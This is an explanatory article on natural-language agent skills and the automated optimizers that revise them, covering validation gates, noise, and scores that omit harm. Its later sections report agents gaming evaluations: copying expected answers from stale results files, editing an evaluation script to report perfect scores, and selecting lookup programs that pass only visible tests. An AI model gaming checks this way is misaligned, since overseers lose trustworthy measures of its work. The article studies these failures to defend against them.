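# Safety and Reliability of AI Agents Whose Tool Use Is Governed by Optimized Natural-Language Skills

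## What a skill is and how it steers tool use

A skill is a text file that an AI agent's language model reads when a task calls for it. It sets out which tools to use, in what order and with what checks. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced the now common file format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard that December. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that several dozen products have since adopted the format, including GitHub Copilot, Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex, and that public marketplaces hold hundreds of thousands of skills. Programs called skill optimizers increasingly write and revise these files. An optimizer edits the text, runs the agent on a set of tasks and keeps the edits that raise the score. It changes a page or two of instructions and leaves the model as it was, but those instructions affect what the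 agent does with a customer's money or a company's files.

### Agents, harnesses and trajectories

A language model only produces text. It becomes an agent when the software around it, called the harness, acts on that text. The harness gives the model a list of tools (such as a web search, a shell command or a payment function), each with a name and the inputs it accepts. A request in the model's output to run one of these tools is a tool call. The harness runs the tool and adds the result to the context, which is the text the model receives as input for its next step. The model then produces either another tool call, which repeats the cycle, or a final answer, which ends the task.

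*Progressive Disclosure of Agent Skills* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from the business-software company Workday, describes a minimal agent as a model and its harness. The harness controls when the model runs, prepares its context and manages the stored skills, which together form a skill bank. These terms are new, and Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) grew out of one contributor's public question about what people mean by "harness" and "scaffold". Anthropic treats the two words as synonyms.

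A trajectory is the record of one run's messages, tool calls, results and final answer. It is good evidence of what an agent did, but it can differ from what happened in the world. In an example from Anthropic, a flight-booking agent ends by reporting that the flight is booked, but the booking succeeded only if a reservation exists in the airline's database.

### An invented example: the refund skill

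Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service agent with one tool for looking up orders, one for issuing refunds and one for reporting a refund's status. The shop, the tools and the skill below are invented.

```
---
name: refund-order
description: Refund a customer's order. Use when a customer
  asks for money back on something they bought.
---
1. Look up the order with get_order.
2. State the refund amount to the customer and wait for a clear yes.
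3. Call issue_refund with the order number and that amount.
4. Call get_refund_status. Report the refund as complete only
   if the status is "posted".
```

Never refund more than the customer paid.
If the order cannot be found, hand the case to a member of staff.
```

A customer writes that the kettle in order 4471 arrived broken and asks for a refund. If the agent follows the skill, the run looks like this:

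| Step | What the agent does | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calls `get_order(order=4471)` | One kettle, $38.00 paid, no earlier refund |
| 2 | Asks the customer to confirm a refund of $38.00 | The customer agrees |
| 3 | Calls `issue_refund(order=4471, amount=38.00)` | Request accepted, reference R-902 |
| 4 | Calls `get_refund_status(refund=R-902)` | Posted |

Only the third step moves money, and the payment function would run without the other three. It cannot check that the customer agreed to the amount, because that agreement exists only as a sentence in the conversation. A reply of "accepted" does not mean the payment has posted, since it can still fail. An agent that skipped the second step, or stopped after the third and announced success, would have made an unverified tool call. This is a call made without checking that it is allowed and appropriate, or one whose result the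 agent relies on without checking it.

### What the file contains

A skill is a folder whose only required file is SKILL.md. The file opens with a header, called the frontmatter, that gives the skill's name and description. The rest is free text, and the format does not require it to include a procedure, a constraint or a check. The folder can also hold scripts, templates and reference documents that the text points to. The programmer Simon Willison, who read the standard for skills the day after its release, called it "deliciously tiny" and "quite heavily under-specified" in *Agent Skills* (Willison, 2025).

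*From Anatomy to Smells* (Hong, Imani and Ahmed, 2026) classified the text of 238 skills from a public marketplace, section by section. Each skill came from a different popular repository. About half of the files (49.2%) had step-by-step instructions, and 39.1% had rules for the agent to follow. Conditions for when to use the skill appeared in 23.1%, and guidance on handling errors in 18.5%. A checklist for reviewing results before finishing appeared in 12.6%, and instructions for running tests in 9.2%. Only 4.2% had a section of constraints meant to prevent undesirable behavior.

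Hong and colleagues then collected advice on writing skills from 29 online sources and built a detector for departures from it. They found that 69% of the files had the agent produce its output once, with no validation loop. In addition, 77% prescribed no way for the agent to ask a human for feedback, and 94% had no wording to discourage it from skipping required steps. These percentages are approximate because most of the detection relies on a language model, which had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.78 against the researchers' own labels. Some skills, such as a guide to house style, also have little to validate. Still, the refund skill above is more careful than many published skills because it includes a confirmation and a final status check.

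### How an agent finds, loads and follows a skill

An agent with a large skill bank cannot hold every procedure in its context at once, so most harnesses load skills in stages, a design known as progressive disclosure. Anthropic's product documentation, *Agent Skills*, describes three stages. At startup, the harness puts only each skill's name and description into the context, which takes about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or a piece of one). When a request matches a description, the model issues a command that reads the body of the skill's SKILL.md file, normally under 5,000 tokens. Further files load only if the body refers to them and the task needs them. The agent can also run a skill's scripts and see their output, but their code never enters the context.

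The shop's agent might therefore start a conversation with the names and descriptions of forty skills in its context, but none of their procedures. The customer's message about the kettle matches the description of the refund skill, so the model requests that file, which adds the four steps to its context.

The model itself judges whether a skill matches a request. Li and colleagues write this judgment as a function *r*(*q*, *m*) that takes the user's request *q* and a skill's name and description *m* and returns 1 or 0, but no separate program computes it. Whether the model uses a skill's procedure therefore depends on how the description is worded. *Is Progressive Disclosure All You Need for Long-Context Agents?* (2026) cites an audit of 138,000 public skill files in which valid metadata made skills reliably retrievable. According to OpenAI's *Agent Skills*, Codex caps its initial list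 of skills at roughly 2% of the model's context window; when many skills are installed, it shortens the descriptions and may omit some skills. Users can bypass the matching by invoking a skill by name, and Anthropic recommends switching off automatic selection for workflows with side effects, such as deploying software.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often the matching works. They put a random code in the body of every skill, named a subject such as travel, and asked the agent for the code in the relevant skill. With 50 skills in the bank, the open-weight model Qwen3-14B succeeded in 13% of runs when the harness loaded every skill in full and in 72% when it loaded them in stages, which also cut token use by 82%. But with 20 skills, staged loading lowered the smaller Qwen3-8B's success rate from 68% to 38%. Both models are small and dated, so the rates are weak evidence about current frontier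 agents, but they show that an agent can fail to load the right skill even when it is in the bank.

An agent may also fail to follow a skill after loading it. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a skill's text enters the conversation as a single message and stays there for the session; the harness does not read the file again. When a conversation grows too long, the harness summarizes it and re-attaches the first 5,000 tokens of each recently used skill, up to 25,000 tokens in total, so older skills can drop out. But Anthropic notes that when a skill seems to stop influencing the model, its text is usually still present and the model is choosing other tools or approaches.

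### Skills, tools, prompts and weights

A tool performs an operation, such as sending $38.00 to a card. OpenAI's *Skills* assigns live data, authentication, authorization and actions to the server that provides the tools, while the skill supplies the workflow, including when to call each tool and how to handle incomplete results. Without the refund skill, the agent could still issue refunds but would have no written procedure for doing so.

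Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, make the difference formal. They define a skill as a tuple *S* = (*C*, π, *T*, *R*):

- *C* is the condition under which the skill applies. For the refund skill, a customer wants money back.
- π is the policy, which maps what the agent has observed so far to its next action. Here it is the numbered steps.
- *T* is the condition for stopping: the refund has posted, or a member of staff has the case.
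- *R* is the interface by which an agent or another program can call the skill, here little more than a name.

A tool has an interface but no policy of its own. The definition covers skills written in code and in prose, and the difference matters for safety. A computer evaluates *C* and *T* the same way every time when they are code, but in a SKILL.md file they are sentences, and the model has to work out on each run whether "a clear yes" describes what the customer just wrote.

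A system prompt is the standing text that an operator places before every conversation. It contains the descriptions of skills, while their bodies are loaded when needed. The same skill file can serve several agents. The separation between skills and the system prompt is not strict, since a harness without file access can paste a whole skill into the prompt. A skill does not change the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training. *AtomSearch* (Tong, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes skills as adapting "frozen models through editable external instructions".

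### Advice and permission

A skill is advice, however it is worded. The model interprets it together with everything else in the context and usually, but not always, acts on it. A permission is a rule that software applies to a tool call, regardless of what the model has read. Claude Code, for example, checks proposed calls against lists of rules that deny a call, ask the user or allow it. Anthropic says that instructions shape what Claude tries to do but do not change what Claude Code allows.

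The refund skill contains the line "Never refund more than the customer paid," which works only when the model follows it. The shop could instead program the payment function to reject any amount above the order total. If programmed correctly, that limit holds even when the skill is missing, badly edited or contradicted by something else in the conversation. Other lines are harder to replace with code. Software can easily compare two amounts, but deciding whether a customer has understood and accepted an offer takes the kind of judgment the shop uses a language model for.

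A skill file's header may include a field named `allowed-tools`. Despite its name, Anthropic explains that in Claude Code this field lets the listed tools run without asking the user while the skill is active, and every other tool remains callable. Anthropic says the field does not apply at all in its software development kit, which programmers use to build their own agents. The standard permits both behaviors because it does not require the declaration to be enforced. Li and colleagues explain that if *A* is everything the agent can do and *D* is what a skill declares, nothing in the standard confines the agent to *D*. For example, a refund skill that listed only `get_order` would not stop the agent from issuing refunds.

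### Where skills come from, and why people optimize them

Many skills are written by people who know the job. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) compares writing a skill to putting together an onboarding guide for a new employee. A language model can draft the file more quickly from a description of the task. A model can also turn the successes and mistakes of past runs into instructions.

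Untested drafts can make an agent perform worse. Jiang and colleagues report that on a benchmark called SkillsBench, curated skills raised agents' success rates by 16.2 percentage points on average, while skills that the models generated for themselves lowered them by 1.3. The effect can also vary widely between tasks. In *SkillOpt*, Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 a skill drafted in one attempt by a stronger model, and its score on a test of questions about office documents fell from 50.0 to 20.4. On a test of reading scanned documents, a draft raised its score from 77.6 to 90.4. Because a harmful skill can look plausible, reading it may not reveal whether it will help. Skill optimizers such as SkillOpt therefore automate the process of testing each version and keeping what works.

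Developers could improve the model instead, but the weights of many leading models are closed to outsiders, and training open ones is expensive. SkillOpt's finished skills are also short enough, at roughly 300 to 2,000 tokens, for a person to read in a few minutes and correct by hand. A team can move the file to another model or harness.

These advantages depend on what the score measures. Suppose the shop optimizes its refund skill on practice cases in which every customer agrees to the amount and every refund posts. Steps 2 and 4 then add nothing to the score, so a shorter version without them would score equally well. By selecting a version for its score, the shop would also be choosing which tools its agent calls when it handles payments.

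## How a skill is optimized, and what the score leaves out

SkillOpt, which researchers at Microsoft and three Chinese universities released in May 2026, adapts neural-network training methods to a text file. One model, the target, attempts tasks with the current skill in its context. A second model, often a stronger one, edits the skill. The developers supply tasks that a program can grade and divide them into three sets. Results on the training tasks guide the edits, results on the validation tasks determine which edits are kept, and results on the test tasks measure the finished skill.

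### One round of SkillOpt

At the start of each round, the target model attempts a batch of training tasks, 40 by default, and the harness stores every trajectory with a score between 0 and 1. For the refund skill, a run might score 1 if the right amount reaches the right card and the closing message follows the shop's template.

The editing model then reads failed and successful trajectories separately, in groups of eight. Yang and colleagues use groups because a single failure often suggests a fix for that one case, while several together can reveal a recurring mistake. The model derives corrections from the failures and uses the successes to derive rules that preserve what already works. It writes each proposal as a list of edits that add, replace or delete a passage. It then merges the lists, removes duplicates and gives corrections priority.

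An edit budget limits how much the skill can change in one round. The editing model ranks the merged edits by expected usefulness, and SkillOpt applies only the top few. By default, it applies up to four early in a run and up to two by the end.

The result is a candidate skill, which must pass the validation gate. The target model attempts the validation tasks with the candidate skill, and SkillOpt keeps the candidate only if its average score is strictly higher than the current skill's. All the edits in a candidate are accepted or rejected together. For the comparison, SkillOpt reuses the score it stored when it first evaluated the current skill.

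When the gate rejects a candidate, SkillOpt saves to a buffer the failed edits and the drop in score. The editing model receives this buffer for the rest of the epoch (one pass through the training tasks) so it can avoid repeating those edits.

SkillOpt also makes a slower update to catch changes that a single batch would not show. From the second epoch on, it runs the same 20 training tasks with both the previous epoch's skill and the current one. Based on which tasks improved, got worse or stayed the same, the editing model writes guidance into a section of the skill that ordinary edits cannot change. It also keeps notes for itself on which kinds of edit have helped. Yang and colleagues state that the new guidance must pass the validation gate too. But Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran the released code and report in *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?*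 that the guidance enters the skill without a validation check.

The selection rule fits in two lines. Let *r*(*s*, *x*) be the score on task *x* with skill *s*, and let there be *n* validation tasks:

*R*(*s*) = (1/*n*) Σ *r*(*s*, *x*), summed over the validation tasks

*ŝ* = arg max *R*(*s*), over the candidate skills

SkillOpt approaches this maximum step by step, replacing *s* with a candidate *s′* only when *R*(*s′*) > *R*(*s*).

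### What SkillOpt gained

Yang and colleagues tested SkillOpt on six benchmarks covering question answering, documents, spreadsheets, mathematics and simulated household tasks. Optimized skills raised GPT-5.5's average score from 58.8 without a skill to 82.3. The gains were largest on tasks that require a fixed procedure and an exact answer format. The score on SpreadsheetBench, which tests spreadsheet editing, rose from 41.8 to 80.7, while the score on SearchQA, which tests answering questions from search results, rose from 77.7 to 87.3. SkillOpt matched or beat every rival method in all 52 combinations of model, benchmark and harness, and its skills kept some of their benefit when used with other models and harnesses.

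However, the comparison with no skill overstates the benefit of optimization, because skills written by human experts already raised GPT-5.5's average to 73.7, which accounts for 14.9 of the 23.5 points gained. The headline scores on SearchQA, SpreadsheetBench and LiveMathematicianBench (a multiple-choice mathematics test, LiveMath for short) also equal the best results from Yang and colleagues' tests of different edit budgets and schedules. The default settings scored a little lower, as the first row below shows. If the researchers picked the settings by test score, the headline gains are somewhat too high, though a rise from 41.8 to 77.5 on SpreadsheetBench would still be large.

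| Version of SkillOpt (GPT-5.5) | SearchQA | SpreadsheetBench | LiveMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 87.1 | 77.5 | 61.3 |
| No edit budget | 84.6 | 75.7 | 57.3 |
| No buffer of rejected edits | 85.5 | 72.9 | 58.9 |
| No notes for the editing model | 85.1 | 75.7 | 58.1 |
| No notes and no slow update | 86.3 | 55.0 | 59.7 |

The clearest result is that removing the notes and slow update lowered the SpreadsheetBench score by 22.5 points. Many of the other differences are small enough to be noise, since two results listed with the same edit budget of four differ by 4.8 points on LiveMath. Yang and colleagues report no test without the validation gate, though they credit it with keeping harmful edits out. When smaller target models edited their own skills, the gain was 56% to 74% of that achieved with GPT-5.5 as editor.

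### Other ways to optimize a skill

GEPA began as an optimizer for prompts. Like SkillOpt, it has a model reflect on the logs of past runs, but it picks which skill to revise from all those that are best on at least one validation task, rather than always taking the one with the best average. A skill with a mediocre average can therefore still be developed if it solves an unusual case. According to Zhou and colleagues, GEPA first compares a rewritten skill with its parent on a small training batch and runs the full validation set only if the new version scores higher. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, GPT-5.5 averaged 73.4 with GEPA's skills, about the same as with expert-written ones.

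EvoSkill revises a folder of skills by analyzing failures, and keeps a revision if it raises success on held-out tasks. According to Yang and colleagues, it has no edit budget and keeps no record of rejected edits. With GPT-5.5 in the Codex harness, it raised the SpreadsheetBench score from 27.5 to 67.5, compared with 85.0 for SkillOpt. But it lowered the SearchQA score from 81.8 to 61.4, so checking revisions on held-out tasks did not guarantee better results on new tasks.

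Many real tasks have no reference answers to grade against. *Self-Supervised Skill Optimization* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the grader with a language-model judge. Its optimizer, SSO, writes three alternative skills, runs them on the same tasks as the current one, and has the judge pick the better run. Another model call lists how the runs differed in behavior, without access to the judge's choices. SSO then raises or lowers each behavior's score based on those choices. If the judge picks a run with two new behaviors, each gains half a point. SSO writes a new skill from the highest-ranked behaviors and keeps it if it wins more validation comparisons than it loses. GPT-5.5 averaged 79.2 with these skills, close to SkillOpt's 82.3. The paper also tests the effect of removing the validation gate, which the SkillOpt study did not. With GPT-5.4-mini, removing it lowered scores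 by 5.0, 2.1 and 1.6 points on three benchmarks.

Prompt2Skill, which Ni, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PROMPT2SKILL*, describe, needs only a sentence or two about the task. It finds or generates practice data and infers a grading rule from the description. To accept an edit, it compares the old and new skills on a fresh batch. If *w* tasks succeed only with the new skill and *l* only with the old one, the new skill must win more than it loses and reach

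*z* = (|*w* − *l*| − 1) / √(*w* + *l*) ≥ 1

Six wins and two losses pass (*z* = 1.06), but five wins and two losses do not (*z* = 0.76). This standard is looser than the 1.96 of a conventional significance test but stricter than SkillOpt's, which requires only a single extra success. The method uses a separate validation set once, at the end, to choose among the accepted versions. Ni and colleagues report an average gain of 10.8 points over prompting without a skill. Because the grading rule comes from the description, the score may leave out a requirement that the user forgot to mention.

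*SYNAPSE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats a skill as a program with bugs. Its system, Synapse, uses fixed rules to extract the parts of the text that resemble code: actions, conditions and references to data. When a task fails, the agent reports which instructions it used, and a repair model proposes a change to a specific instruction. Synapse applies the change without altering the text of any other instruction. It then reruns tasks that used the edited instruction or a related one, and accepts the change only if it raises the number of passes on a separate validation set. On two question-answering benchmarks, Synapse beat SkillOpt by 2.4 to 4.5 points. Neither benchmark required a sequence of actions, so these results are weak evidence about agents that move money or change files.

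### Gains that fail to hold up

Optimizers seem to help less when tasks are long and the starting skill is already good. Zhou and colleagues ran GEPA, SkillOpt and a third optimizer, SkillAdam, with the models DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GPT-6-Luna. The tasks were repairing computer systems from a terminal, serving simulated customers and carrying out business workflows. Every run began with the same hand-written skill, which told the agent to verify its work before claiming to have finished. On test tasks, the sixteen learned skills had an average success rate 0.1 percentage points higher than the starting skill's. Individual skills ranged from 11.1 points worse to 6.4 points better, and only one improved on the starting skill by more than the starting skill's own results varied between runs.

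The starting skill explains part of the difference from Yang and colleagues' results. When Zhou and colleagues began with a skill that contained little more than "Solve the task," SkillOpt and GEPA raised GPT-6-Luna's success on business workflows by 18.3 and 19.4 points. But this only matched the runs that started from the hand-written skill, and success on the customer-service tasks did not improve. Zhou and colleagues also gave SkillOpt one pass through the training tasks in most runs, while its developers used four. The two studies are compatible if an optimizer mostly supplies procedures that a competent author would have written.

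In *From Agent Failures to Text Policies*, Ray and Goyal (2026) separated the ability to follow good instructions from the ability to learn them. They tested two small models, each with seven billion parameters, on text-based games. Short rules written by people raised the success rate from 15.6% to 20.6%. With rules that a model derived from step-by-step records of past runs, the success rate was 1.9 points lower than with a fixed prompt. With GEPA, it was 1.25 points higher than with the fixed prompt (95% interval −3.1 to +5.6). The researchers audited 32 learned rules and judged only seven to be grounded strategies that an agent could carry out. Sixteen were shortcuts, wrong, or malformed, and the other nine were too generic. Both models are far weaker than current frontier models, and in the GEPA runs the same small model played the games and wrote the rules. People also told the agents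 which human-written rules applied to which game, but gave no such guidance for the learned rules.

An average can also rise while tasks that used to work start to fail. The optimizer in *SKILLGEN* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) runs each validation task with and without the skill, then subtracts regressions (successes that the skill broke) from repairs (failures that it fixed). It activates a skill only if the difference reaches a set minimum. Across 80 combinations of model and held-out test, scores improved in 50, stayed the same in 25 and fell in 5, by up to 5 points. Ma and colleagues note that accepted skills can still overgeneralize.

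One DocVQA skill in Synapse's records included an instruction to leave out units, so the agent shortened a printed turnover of "41,809.82 crores" to "41,809.82", which is too small by a factor of ten million. A patch fixed this kind of error, but it also led the agent to add a comma to a written-out amount on a receipt, and the grader marked the previously correct answer wrong. Synapse detected this regression in its preliminary tests and ranked the patch lower, but accepted it because total passes on the validation set went up.

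### How chance lets a useless edit through

A language model can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next, so validation scores vary even when the skill does not. Suppose there are 40 validation tasks, the agent solves each with a probability of 80%, and an edit changes nothing. Run the current and edited skills afresh, with every result independent. Each score then follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 32 and a standard deviation of about 2.5. The two scores tie about 11% of the time. Since neither skill is better, each wins half of the remaining cases:

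*P*(useless edit wins) = (1 − 0.11) / 2 ≈ 0.44

A gate that rejects ties would therefore still accept this edit 44% of the time.

A useless edit is less likely to be accepted once the current skill has won a comparison. A skill that won by scoring 35 out of 40 probably had some luck, and SkillOpt requires later candidates to beat that score. A useless edit now needs at least 36, which happens less than 8% of the time. If every candidate is equally good, the *k*-th candidate must beat *k* earlier scores and has at most a 1 in *k* + 1 chance of doing so. Ten useless candidates would therefore produce about two acceptances on average, or slightly fewer because of ties.

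A high stored score also blocks real improvements. An edit that raised the true success rate from 80% to 85% would beat a stored score of 35 out of 40 only about 26% of the time. The winning score overstates the skill's quality. The best of eight candidates that improved nothing would average about 35.4, more than eight percentage points above the true rate.

SkillOpt's large gains on separate test tasks are better evidence that its gate works than the number of accepted edits, because luck on the validation set does not carry over to those tasks. In the runs that Yang and colleagues examined, the optimizer accepted between one and four updates per benchmark, which they take as direct evidence that the gate works. By the arithmetic above, a gate that received only useless edits would also accept a few and reject most.

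An agent nearly always or nearly never solves many real tasks, which reduces the variation between runs. Zhou and colleagues allowed for this by estimating each task's difficulty from repeated runs. In their simulations, a gate that compares single runs accepted unchanged skills 24% to 41% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Requiring a candidate to win twice cut this to between 6% and 17% and kept 55% to 94% of edits that truly solved two more tasks. This requires a second validation run for every candidate that wins its first.

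### Harm that the score does not include

More validation runs would reduce the noise in *R*, but they would not add anything to what *R* measures. Let *c*(*s*) be the average amount of some harm that skill *s* causes and the grader does not record, such as refunds issued without the customer's agreement. The gate accepts a candidate *s′* if

*R*(*s′*) > *R*(*s*)

SkillOpt's rule does not include the harm *c*. An edit that raises *R* therefore passes whatever it does to *c*, even if the grader scores every task correctly. To account for harm, the developers would have to measure it and change the rule. They could subtract a penalty, comparing *R* − λ*c* for some λ > 0, or require that *c*(*s′*) be no higher than *c*(*s*).

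Consider the refund skill again, with 40 validation cases in which every customer agrees to the amount and every payment posts. The current version passes 32. Five of the failures occur because the agent writes "$38" in its closing message where the template requires "$38.00." The editing model proposes a candidate with two edits:

- Add: "Write every amount with two decimal places."
- Delete: "State the refund amount to the customer and wait for a clear yes."

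Ignoring noise, the new version passes 37 cases and the gate accepts it. But the agent, which never moved money without asking under the old version, now does so in every run.

The deletion alone would have left the score at 32, and SkillOpt would have rejected it as a tie. Rejecting ties protects a skill from pointless deletions. That protection fails when a candidate combines a deletion with a useful edit, and it can also fail because of noise in the scores. The deletion could also raise the score by itself, for instance if some runs were failing because they reached a turn limit.

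The shop could add cases in which the customer refuses the refund. Suppose two of the 40 cases are like this and the current version handles both correctly. Without the confirmation step, the agent fails both, but the formatting rule still fixes five others. The net gain is three, so the gate accepts the candidate again. An average lets frequent small improvements outweigh a rare serious error, so a step that must never be removed needs its own pass-or-fail test.

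This argument shows which edits the gate would let through, but not how often editing models propose them. Zhou and colleagues measured the number of input tokens the agent reads, which the score also leaves out but which is easier to count than unauthorized refunds. They could compare 59 DeepSeek edits with a parent skill. Token use rose with 73% of the edits the optimizers kept and 76% of those they rejected, so selecting for success did almost nothing to filter out the increases. On average, agents read about 16% more input tokens with the learned skills than with the starting skill. Adding token use to the gate would not have been enough, because only five of the 59 edits preserved validation success without adding tokens, so the editing model would also have needed to propose different edits.

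Optimization seems to add or remove checks depending on whether they raise the score. In ALFWorld, the benchmark of simulated household tasks, the accepted edits told a small model to take the next useful action instead of examining or verifying again, and its success rate rose from 49.3% to 74.6%. On SpreadsheetBench, the accepted edits told the agent to reopen the saved workbook and check it for blanks. About half the rules that the optimizers added in Zhou and colleagues' DeepSeek runs also required the agent to verify something. The careful starting skill was not the only cause, because checking also increased when GPT-6-Luna's business-workflow runs started from the minimal skill. The share of those runs in which the agent read data back after its last change rose from 54% to at least 97%.

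This is evidence against the idea that optimizers simply remove safeguards. But the graders in these tests inspect the final result, so a check that catches a wrong result can raise the score, whereas asking a customer for permission doesn't change the result if the customer would have said yes.

### Can people catch what the gate misses?

The main defense of the method is that its skills are short enough for people to read. In Microsoft's summary, Yang and colleagues describe the finished skill as "neither an opaque parameter blob nor an ever-growing log." SkillOpt also records whether it applied or skipped each proposed edit, so a developer can trace every change and restore an earlier version. In the refund example, the log would show the deleted confirmation step in plain English, whereas changes to a model's weights offer no comparable record.

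Even one accepted update can change a skill substantially. On OfficeQA, the skill grew from 145 tokens to 883 in a single accepted update, and the score rose by 39 points. The gate scores the whole candidate at once, so the log shows which edits were accepted but not which of them helped. If an edit removes a confirmation step, a reviewer who sees the higher score might reasonably take the removal for a harmless simplification, unless someone has written down why the step was there.

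Developers can rely less on the reviewer by controlling what the optimizer may edit. SkillOpt protects one section from ordinary edits, but reserves it for its own slow update. Synapse's edits leave untargeted instructions alone, but its repair model may still target and delete a confirmation step. Ray and Goyal recommend restricting what an update can change, testing protected behavior before deployment, and keeping a way to roll back. For the refund skill, the shop could lock steps 2 and 4 and let the optimizer revise the rest.

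## When the optimizer exploits errors in the score

The grader in the refund example was right about everything it checked, but graders can also make mistakes. Suppose the shop wants its grader to confirm that each refund went through, but the grader only searches the agent's closing message for the words "refund complete". An agent would pass if it wrote those words after a failed payment. An edit telling the agent to end every conversation with them would raise the score, so the validation gate would keep the edit.

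When the score is wrong, the bad behavior itself earns points, whereas an agent usually gains nothing by failing to ask for the customer's consent under a correct score that leaves consent out. The shop would fix that omission by measuring consent as well, but it would fix an error by looking up the payment's status instead of searching for a phrase.

The score can be written as *R*(*s*) = *Q*(*s*) + *e*(*s*), where *Q* is the quality the score is supposed to measure and *e* is the scorer's error. If *e* is the same for every skill, the ranking is still correct. If it varies, the skill with the highest *R* tends to have a high *e* as well as a high *Q*. Trying many candidates is enough to find such errors, even if nothing in the search identifies them as errors. If one candidate in a hundred triggers a large error that raises its score, a search through a hundred independent candidates has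 a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63% chance of including at least one such candidate, which the gate will then favor.

An optimizer can also exploit a score that omits enough of the task. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) showed coding agents correct tests of individual features and hid tests that combined those features. On one task, a search had already produced a genuine C compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but it instead selected a program that looked up stored outputs for the visible tests. That program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agents built features that worked only in isolation. One database, for example, passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones.

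### A field study of failing scores

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running optimization loops for prompts and skills in production. The loops used ten test sets of 9 to 100 cases each. Nine sets covered contract review and compliance, and in the tenth a model rated code quality. Language models did much of the grading. Wahi counts eleven failure modes (the catalog has twelve entries) and sorts them into four classes by where the error arises.

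| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Judge bias | The judge gave 4 out of 5 for robustness to a program that leaks memory until it crashes; a human expert gave it 1 |
| Harness and metric failures | A correct quotation from a contract failed because it shared too few words with the reference quotation |
| Ground-truth errors | An import program labeled a non-compliant contract as compliant |
| Reward hacking | An agent copied the expected answer from a stored file |

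Reward hacking means raising the measured score without doing the intended task better. Wahi's explanation is that a single component often held too many powers at once, such as proposing an edit and approving it. PROCTOR, the system Wahi built in response, divides them. An orchestrator is the only component with tools; it runs the tests and applies edits. Three language-model roles work without tools or file access: a Critic diagnoses failures, an Optimizer drafts edits and a Teacher grades the drafts. *M* is 1 if an edit *p* passes a set of mechanical checks, and *T* is 1 if the Teacher approves it. PROCTOR applies the edit to skill *S* only if both are 1, and keeps it only if the pass rate on the training cases does not fall:

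*R*(*S* ⊕ *p*) ≥ *R*(*S*)

The Teacher cannot override a failed mechanical check. But this rule accepts edits that leave the score unchanged, which SkillOpt rejects. If every test customer agrees to the refund, deleting the confirmation step would not change the score, so the edit would be accepted unless the Teacher objected.

*EvoSkill v2* (2026) also applies this separation to choosing test cases. An agent that sets up the evaluation must not also write the skills, because it could then raise a low score by changing which examples count.

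### The deleted rubric

In the code-rating loop, a second model rewrote the judge's instructions, and the harness kept the version whose ratings came closest to reference ratings on a five-point scale. In an early prototype, one edit replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then produced prose with no ratings, which the harness could not parse, so the harness silently entered a 3 for every quality. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, so the harness kept the placeholder.

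Giving every program a 3 can produce the lowest average error because 3 is near the middle of the scale. If experts give three programs 2, 3 and 4, a constant 3 is off by 0.67 on average, while a lenient judge that gives 4, 4 and 5 is off by 1.33.

PROCTOR now tries each edit on a copy and rejects it if the instructions no longer parse or if the declared output format changes. Other mechanical checks allow at most two instruction edits and one new example at a time (five edits when the Critic calls for restructuring). They also search the added text for instructions to read files, browse or run commands. These checks take almost no compute. In one run on the hundred-case set, the three models' whole exchange used about 15,000 tokens, while the evaluation used about 45 million. The harness should also be fixed to count an answer it cannot parse as a failure instead of giving it a default rating.

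### Agents that read the answers

In early test runs, agents had file tools, and the results of previous evaluations were still in the workspace. Agents listed the folder, opened an old results file, found the expected answer for the current case and copied it. One agent wrote in its recorded reasoning, "We will output this exact string." The skill passed 100% of 47 contract cases in these runs, but 68.1% after Wahi removed the tools and the old results. Across six sets, every run with access to the answers scored 100%, while runs without access scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

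The clean scores may understate what the agents could do, because Wahi removed the tools along with the answers. In one baseline without tools, four cases timed out because the prompt told the agent to read a file it could no longer open. The logs are still strong evidence of copying. An optimization loop that relies on scores inflated by copying cannot distinguish good skills from bad ones, and it may favor edits that send agents looking for files. PROCTOR's checks rejected three edits that told the agent to read files or run commands.

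The main remedy is an isolated test environment that contains no answers. *Evo-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models improve agent harnesses, gives each agent a fresh workspace and a copy of the task without answers or scoring fields. The scoring files also need protection. In *Harmony Harness*, Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) optimized entire harnesses, including their skills, to write secure code. When they deliberately ran without the container and did not restore protected files, the agent edited the evaluation script, and the reported scores were 100% on every measure.

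Even with these isolation defenses in place, another run scored 100% for working and secure code on the 30 tasks used in the search, compared with 46.7% for the original harness. Yu and colleagues inspected the code and found that it was not secure. The optimizer had read the grader's raw error output, and the acceptance rule used scores from the same tasks.

A badly written case exposed the copying in Wahi's contract set. Its reference answer required the agent to report an ordinary period as a fatal compliance violation. The contract does not support that conclusion, so an agent that passed had probably seen the answer. PROCTOR now includes such a case, called a canary, in its test sets, and a perfect score triggers an audit. For the refund skill, a canary might be a $38.00 order whose stored answer is a refund of $41.17.

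In a theoretical companion paper, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) cautions that passing a canary suggests cheating but does not prove it, since an ambiguous case or an unrelated bug could also produce a pass. An agent could cheat selectively and still fail the canary. Canary results belong outside the main score, which would otherwise reward an invalid answer.

### The wrong label

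Human reviewers labeled the contracts, but the program that imported their labels marked a contract compliant whenever a particular string was missing from its record, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation. One agreement lacked mandatory tax clauses. The agent correctly pointed this out, but the judge followed the label and marked the answer as a false alarm. The optimizer then treated the correct answer as the failure to fix and deleted the tax rules from the prompt.

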